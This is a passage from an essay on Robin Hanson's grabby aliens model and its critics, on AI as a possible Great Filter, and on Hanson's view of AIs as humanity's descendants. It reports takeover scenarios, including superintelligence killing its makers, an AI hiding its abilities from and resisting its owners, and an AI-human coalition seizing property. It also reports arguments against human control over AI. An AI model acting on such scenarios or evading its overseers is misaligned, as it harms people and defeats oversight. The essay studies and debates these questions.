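If civilizations like ours appear in unoccupied space at a rate *γ*, the number of observers in our position is proportional to *γ* times *e* to the power −*γqv*³*S*, where *S* is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The exponential is the share of space that is still unoccupied. Olson and Ord treat *γ* as extremely uncertain and give each order of magnitude the same initial probability. Summing over all values of *γ* leaves a factor of 1/(*qv*³). The initial probability of each value of *q* must therefore be divided by *q*, and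 that of each speed *v* by *v*³, before rescaling so that the total is one. Low values of *q* and *v* become more probable because they leave room for many civilizations like ours.

Suppose someone thinks the practical speed limit is equally likely to be a tenth or nine tenths of light speed. After this adjustment, they would think the lower speed is 99.9% likely.

A survey that finds nothing then raises the estimated speed again, because slower civilizations would be visible for longer. If the survey was certain to detect every visible grabby civilization, the two speeds are equally likely again. If it had only a 50% chance of detecting each one, the lower speed is 63% likely. Olson and Ord do not estimate how thorough existing observations are. If grabby civilizations are as conspicuous as Hanson and colleagues assume, existing observations are in effect a survey that would have detected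 every visible one.

On that view, an empty sky gives no reason to prefer high speeds to low ones, contrary to what Hanson and colleagues conclude. The conclusions differ because the underlying assumptions allow different numbers of aliens. Hanson and colleagues treat our date as typical, which implies that a large part of the universe is already occupied, so only high speeds can explain why we see nobody. Olson and Ord allow *γ* to be very low, so an empty sky can also mean that there are few aliens. Their result seriously qualifies the claim that the speed can be measured, because it shows how much the measurement depends on assuming that our date is typical.

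No survey result changes the adjustment to *q*, not even the discovery of an expanding civilization. One cannot assume that the low chance of expanding merely reflects a peaceful preference for staying at home, because if *q* is the chance of surviving multiplied by an independent chance of choosing to expand, the same adjustment applies to both. The estimate of *q* would return to its original value only once humanity began to expand, too late to be useful as a warning.

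Olson and Ord suggest a test using Breakthrough Starshot, a project that aims to send tiny probes to the stars at a fifth of light speed. By their reasoning, the project should run into frustrating difficulties close to the practical limit. If much higher speeds turn out to be feasible, something is wrong with the self-indication assumption or their model of the universe, and their pessimism about human survival also loses its support.

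### Slow, rare or invisible aliens

If grabby civilizations expanded at only a tenth of light speed, we would be more likely than not to see an empty sky only if they occupied less than about 0.07% of the universe. Humanity would then be one of the very first grabby civilizations, and the deadline would no longer make our arrival date look typical. So the explanation of humanity's early arrival works only if expansion is fast or aliens are hard to see.

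Hanson thinks high speeds are feasible. In an October 2022 post, collected in *Our Future*, he argues that a civilization could use vast resources to accelerate tiny seeds, which would then grow using material at their destination. Moving large cargoes at more than about 2% of light speed might take too many resources, but the frontier would not depend on such cargoes.

There may also be no grabby aliens at all, which would explain the empty sky however fast such civilizations could expand. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, shows how rare they would have to be. This newer model drops the disputed hard-steps assumption and uses a constant rate of origins per galaxy, an expansion speed and an earliest starting date. If origins become possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and expansion proceeds at a tenth of light speed, half the universe is occupied today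 if one galaxy in a million has ever produced an expanding civilization. Near light speed, one in a billion is enough. Ten times as many origins would fill 99.9% of the universe.

In Hanson's model, the rate at which civilizations begin rises steeply with time, so most have begun recently and have had less time to spread. Filling the same share of space at a given speed therefore takes far more civilizations.

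These results show that very few origins would be enough, but not that any have occurred. Kipping finds that the self-sampling assumption offers little guidance on whether any have. Under the self-indication assumption, the number of observers like us is proportional to *λ* times *e* to the power −*bλ*, where *λ* is the rate of origins and *b* is a constant. That number is greatest when about 63% of the universe is occupied. This is not far from the 40 to 50% in Hanson's model, although Kipping does not use hard steps or treat our date as typical. He does assume that civilizations like ours become more common in proportion to expanding ones.

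If slow settlers had half filled the universe, our sky could look empty only if the galaxies they occupied looked ordinary. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) objects to the grabby aliens model on the grounds that if expansion leaves only a faint signature, our failure to see a frontier is much weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues had considered a version of this possibility. If alien territory looks only subtly different from outside, but we would still notice being inside it, their estimates of when civilizations begin still hold. But the expansion speed could then be low, and astronomers might find the borders of alien territory as long circular arcs across the sky.

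Hanson has a separate hypothesis about what UFOs would be if some were alien craft. In *UFOs*, he suggests that life spread among the young stars that formed alongside the Sun, and that a civilization from one of those systems reached Earth long ago and enforces a rule against visible expansion. Those aliens would be nearby, related to us and deliberately restrained, whereas grabby aliens arise independently, usually hundreds of millions of light years away, and transform whatever they reach.

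## Where artificial intelligence fits

Godier's description of the episode does not mention artificial intelligence, but Hanson discussed it at length in other interviews that year. AI bears on his work about aliens because it might be the Great Filter and because it might produce humanity's descendants. Hanson has strong views on whether people should try to control what those descendants become.

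### Could AI be the Great Filter?

The astronomer Michael Garrett thinks AI could be the Great Filter. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he argues that civilizations develop powerful AI before they can live on more than one planet, and that few survive this. At first, rival groups build AI into their weapons, and a conflict may escalate to nuclear war faster than anyone intended. Later, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than its makers, no longer needs them and might kill them with an engineered virus. Settlements on several planets would offer some protection, but they could take centuries to establish, while superintelligence may be only decades away.

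Garrett concludes that a technological civilization typically lasts 100 to 200 years. In the Drake equation, he uses 0.1 for the astronomical factors combined and an optimistic 0.1 for the biological ones. The number of civilizations transmitting at any time is then 0.01 times their lifetime in years. That gives one or two in the whole galaxy, few enough that radio searches could easily miss them.

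This could explain why astronomers hear no signals, but not why nobody has expanded. The same figures imply that a new civilization appears in the galaxy about once a century, or 100 million over 10 billion years, and AI would have to stop every one of them. Garrett notes that biologists often prefer far lower values for the biological factors, but then few civilizations would arise, which would explain the silence without AI.

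Hanson raises a more basic objection in Info-Tech Research Group's 2026 interview, *Robin Hanson*. He says that an AI that killed all humans and then transformed the galaxy would not be the Great Filter, because a distant observer could see the transformation whether people or the machines that replaced them had carried it out. To explain a silent sky, the AI would also have to destroy itself or permanently limit its own growth. The researcher Katja Grace made the same point in 2010.

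Garrett accepts that machine civilizations would be especially well suited to space travel. He takes the absence of galaxy-spanning civilizations as a sign that the machines die out too, but he gives little reason why they should. A nuclear war before superintelligence could destroy both people and machines, but a superintelligence that deliberately killed its makers would probably have secured its own survival first. The Mars colony he proposes as insurance would also offer little protection from machines that travel through space more easily than people do.

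The machines might instead survive and stay quiet. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes a 2026 proposal by Sergey Popov that civilizations which leave major decisions to AI may lose interest in settling the galaxy, if their main motives for doing so were prestige and romance. The paper replies that a rational AI would still want backups around other stars, because they would be useful and take few resources. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of light speed has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of perfectly efficient solar panels at Earth's distance from the Sun would collect in about nine hours. Like other social explanations for the silence, Popov's would have to hold almost without exception.

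An empty sky is poor evidence about how often AIs turn on the species that built them, so it gives humans little reason to think AI is safe. If AIs usually killed their makers and then expanded, the grabby civilizations in Hanson's model would be machine civilizations, and our sky could look exactly as it does now.

The economist Wim Naudé is more concerned about AI built by aliens. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that any advanced civilization we meet will probably be an AI, and that it will threaten us, partly because competition for resources favours civilizations that expand. He offers three ways to reconcile this pressure to expand with the fact that we see no aliens: grabby aliens, the Great Filter, and a pattern of settlement that leaves large regions empty.

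His other reason is the "dark forest" hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu. It holds that no civilization can be sure of another's intentions or future strength, so each one hides and destroys any other it finds. Naudé presents this as a game in which aliens who receive a signal from Earth can reply, stay silent or attack. Attacking is their best move, but the chosen payoffs guarantee that result because an attack only benefits the attacker and the other options bring nothing. He mentions that an attack might reveal the attacker's location, but the payoffs don't include this risk.

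Naudé recommends developing AI faster so that humanity can detect and resist alien AI. He cites Hanson's estimate that we might meet grabby aliens in about 500 million years. Spending a century making AI safer would take one five-millionth of that time, so the timescales do not support rushing. He also suggests that superintelligence may be the Great Filter, a technology that every civilization discovers and none survives. But if the machines always die too, there are no alien AIs to detect or resist.

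### AIs as descendants

Hanson thinks people fear AI partly because they treat it as a hostile outsider. In his 2023 Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he calls this "othering" and compares it to how people have treated other groups of humans. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes a June 2022 post in which he likens concerns about AI to concerns about admitting too many immigrants or letting young people question too many traditions.

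Hanson gave a fuller explanation to Info-Tech Research Group. He said evolution has made people suspicious of rivals who live alongside them, even their own cousins, but indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. AIs capable of being our rivals do not exist yet, he argues, and would exist only if we made them, whereas many people who worry about AI imagine it as an alien fleet on its way to Earth. He means "descendant" literally, since he says that in Darwinian theory your descendants are later things that share your features because you caused them to. Humans already pass on many features through culture, and AI would be another way to do it.

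By this definition, an AI that learned from human culture and then killed everyone would still be a descendant, so we cannot tell from the label alone whether to welcome an AI.

Hanson does expect AIs to run the world eventually, much as farmers displaced foragers and industrialists displaced farmers. What he doubts is that a single system will take over suddenly, a scenario known as "foom". He has debated it since 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky made that case on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless in 2023, and Hanson came on soon afterwards to answer it. He said the scenario depends on a series of assumptions:

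- An AI system tries to improve itself and finds one method that is far better than any before it.
- The method works for a very wide range of tasks and keeps working through perhaps ten orders of magnitude of improvement.
- The system's owners notice nothing until it can hide its abilities or resist them.
- Along the way it becomes an agent with plans of its own, and its goals change radically.
- It becomes more powerful than everything else in the world, including all other AIs.

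Hanson considers each of these somewhat unlikely and the whole combination very unlikely. In March 2023 he put the chance that a fast takeoff ends the world below 1%, according to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. He argued there that any corporation is already a superintelligence of a sort. Corporations can do far more than one person and can improve themselves, but they improve slowly and none has taken over the world. Investors already look for the cheapest improvements, so it would be surprising if one small project found a vastly cheaper route that everyone else had missed. A single all-powerful machine might wreck the world in pursuit of a trivial goal, but one of a million similar machines would have to avoid angering the rest.

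Hanson's points about agents and self-improvement described the AI of early 2023 and have become outdated the fastest. His argument that competitors would keep pace does not depend on those points, but his estimate of less than 1% covers only a fast takeoff. In Quillette, he describes another danger, in which a coalition of AIs and human allies seizes most of the world's property and most humans are killed or starve.

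He thinks working adults don't kill retirees for their savings because they fear being punished and becoming the next victims, and that the same fears would discourage such a coalition. This protection is strongest when AIs and humans share the same laws, markets and governments. Hanson told Info-Tech Research Group that AIs living in a separate society might well wonder what humans were doing for them.

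### Expansion or control

Hanson is more worried that humanity will keep too much control over its descendants. He now thinks the most likely future filter is a world government, or something like one, that bans expansion and is competent enough to enforce the ban. A catastrophe seems less likely to stop expansion. He told Info-Tech Research Group that killing 99% of people would probably delay it by less than a million years, and that if humans died out, something else could rise from other apes or from dolphins. The second claim fits poorly with his own work on hard steps. If humanlike intelligence was one of those steps, it would probably not evolve again in the roughly billion years Earth has left.

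Hanson's post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* explains why a government might forbid expansion. While everyone lives around one star, a central authority can limit war and other competition. Colonies around other stars would be much harder to supervise, since even an order sent at light speed takes more than four years to reach the nearest star. The colonists would change, and a single colony that escaped control could bring back unrestrained competition. The risk rises with the number of colonies, the distance between them and the power of their technology. People who valued their government's protections might therefore ban colonization beyond some manageable distance.

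The ban would leave them badly placed if grabby aliens ever arrived, but Hanson doubts that a threat perhaps a billion years away would influence them much. In the *Robin Hanson* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he presented the choice as whether to let competition regain its full force or to suppress and manage it. On Minds Almost Meeting, his podcast with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he said control appeals to many people because they hope a coordinated world could take charge of evolution and history and make society whatever it wants.

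A civilization that chose control would be one of the quiet ones in the grabby aliens model. Bans are unlikely to be universal enough to explain the whole Great Filter, but a ban could plausibly reduce humanity's chance of expanding by a factor of ten or a hundred.

Hanson sees a similar wish for control in efforts to restrain AI. In both cases, people fear that their descendants will change in ways they would not approve of, and want an authority that can prevent it. In his 2022 post, he observes that some people want to design AI so that it won't allow excessive change. In Quillette, he says that giving central powers control over change worldwide may be worth considering, but that AI is not the fundamental problem.

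The comparison has limits. Colonists around another star would take a long time to become a danger to anyone on Earth, whereas AIs will share the planet with us from the start. Someone can also want AI development to slow down until its makers can control the results, yet not want to prevent change forever.

### Would strange descendants be a loss?

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares do not object to descendants merely for being nonhuman. In a 2023 post, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares wrote that a future full of strange minds having their own kinds of fun would be a success. He and Yudkowsky fear that AIs will leave the universe without such minds.

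Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, that what people care about has many parts, and that losing one could ruin the result. For example, an AI might share every human value except the dislike of repetition, and fill the universe with one excellent experience repeated forever. On this view, being made by humans does not guarantee that AIs will inherit what matters.

Hanson replies that values have always changed. People from thousands of years ago would admire our technology, he told Info-Tech Research Group, but would also see that we had abandoned their gods and many of their traditions. They might not want to call us their descendants, though we readily call them our ancestors. He expects future AIs to see themselves as human in the same way. He does not much mind whether they share his culture. He wants a much larger civilization whose members find their lives about as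 worthwhile as most humans have.

Soares could accept nearly all of that. He and Hanson disagree mainly about whether AIs would have such lives if nobody had worked out how to ensure it. Hanson's comparison with our ancestors does not settle this, because our ancestors had human brains and could feel boredom, affection and pleasure, however much their values differed from ours.

His better argument is that companies and customers choose how AIs behave, test them in unusual situations and pay for most mistakes. In Quillette he adds that AIs will have to think and act roughly like humans to fit into jobs designed for humans. That is a good reason to expect familiar behaviour while people are still the customers, but a much weaker one once AIs run the economy and mostly serve each other.

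### Cultural drift and falling fertility

By 2026 Hanson's main concern was that civilization would decline before it produced the descendants he hopes for. He told Info-Tech Research Group that the current wave of excitement about AI is probably not the last one. He now fears a long delay, because he thinks humanity has damaged the process that made it so successful.

That process is cultural evolution. Cultures with harmful habits used to shrink or disappear, while others grew and absorbed their people. Hanson says this works well when there are many cultures, failure has consequences, the world changes slowly and cultures do not change much at random. All four conditions have become worse:

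| Condition | Three centuries ago | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands, with about a thousand people each | A few, with one shared by elites worldwide |
| Consequences of failure | Famine, disease and war destroyed weak cultures | Wealth and peace protect them |
| Time for the world's capacity to double | About 1,000 years | About 20 years |
| Attitude to cultural change | Most people resisted it | Many people admire those who cause it |

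Hanson calls the resulting slide into harmful habits cultural drift. His clearest example is falling fertility, since it is strange for a species to shrink in a time of peace, health and plenty. He admits that his other examples are less certain, which means much of his case depends on fertility.

If nothing changes, Hanson expects the population to fall, innovation to slow and other groups to take over. The most visible candidates are the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews), who resist outside influence and have doubled in number about every 20 years for a century. If their birth rates stayed high and their children stayed in the community, a group of 300,000 would grow to nearly 10 billion after 15 more doublings, or three centuries. Hanson notes that early Christians grew at a similar rate for three centuries before they took over the Roman Empire.

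The new civilization might then grow rich, merge into one culture and decline too. Hanson still expects someone to solve the problem and reach the stars eventually. Even ten thousand years of decline would barely affect his forecasts about aliens, which span hundreds of millions of years. Drift would be a filter only if the cycle never ended.

Hanson does think losing our values would matter to people today. The groups that replace us might reject democracy, gender equality and open inquiry, and he says we should want the future to inherit these values from us. This is in tension with his reply to Yudkowsky that values have always changed. If it would be sad to lose these values to the Amish, that reply is not much comfort about losing them to machines.

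Advanced AI could end the shortage of workers, because AIs could multiply as fast as the market allowed. But it might not end cultural drift. If all AIs inherited today's global culture, there would again be too little variety, and the world might change even faster. Hanson tentatively proposes letting capitalism run all of AI society, including its government and reproduction, so that competition eliminates whatever does not work. He thinks this could fail if people become so fond of AIs that they regulate the market to protect them, or so afraid that they stop AIs from developing their own cultures.

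Competition of this kind would favour productive AIs, whether or not they find their lives worthwhile. In Quillette, Hanson predicts that AIs would earn little more than they need to survive, because they would be easy to copy.
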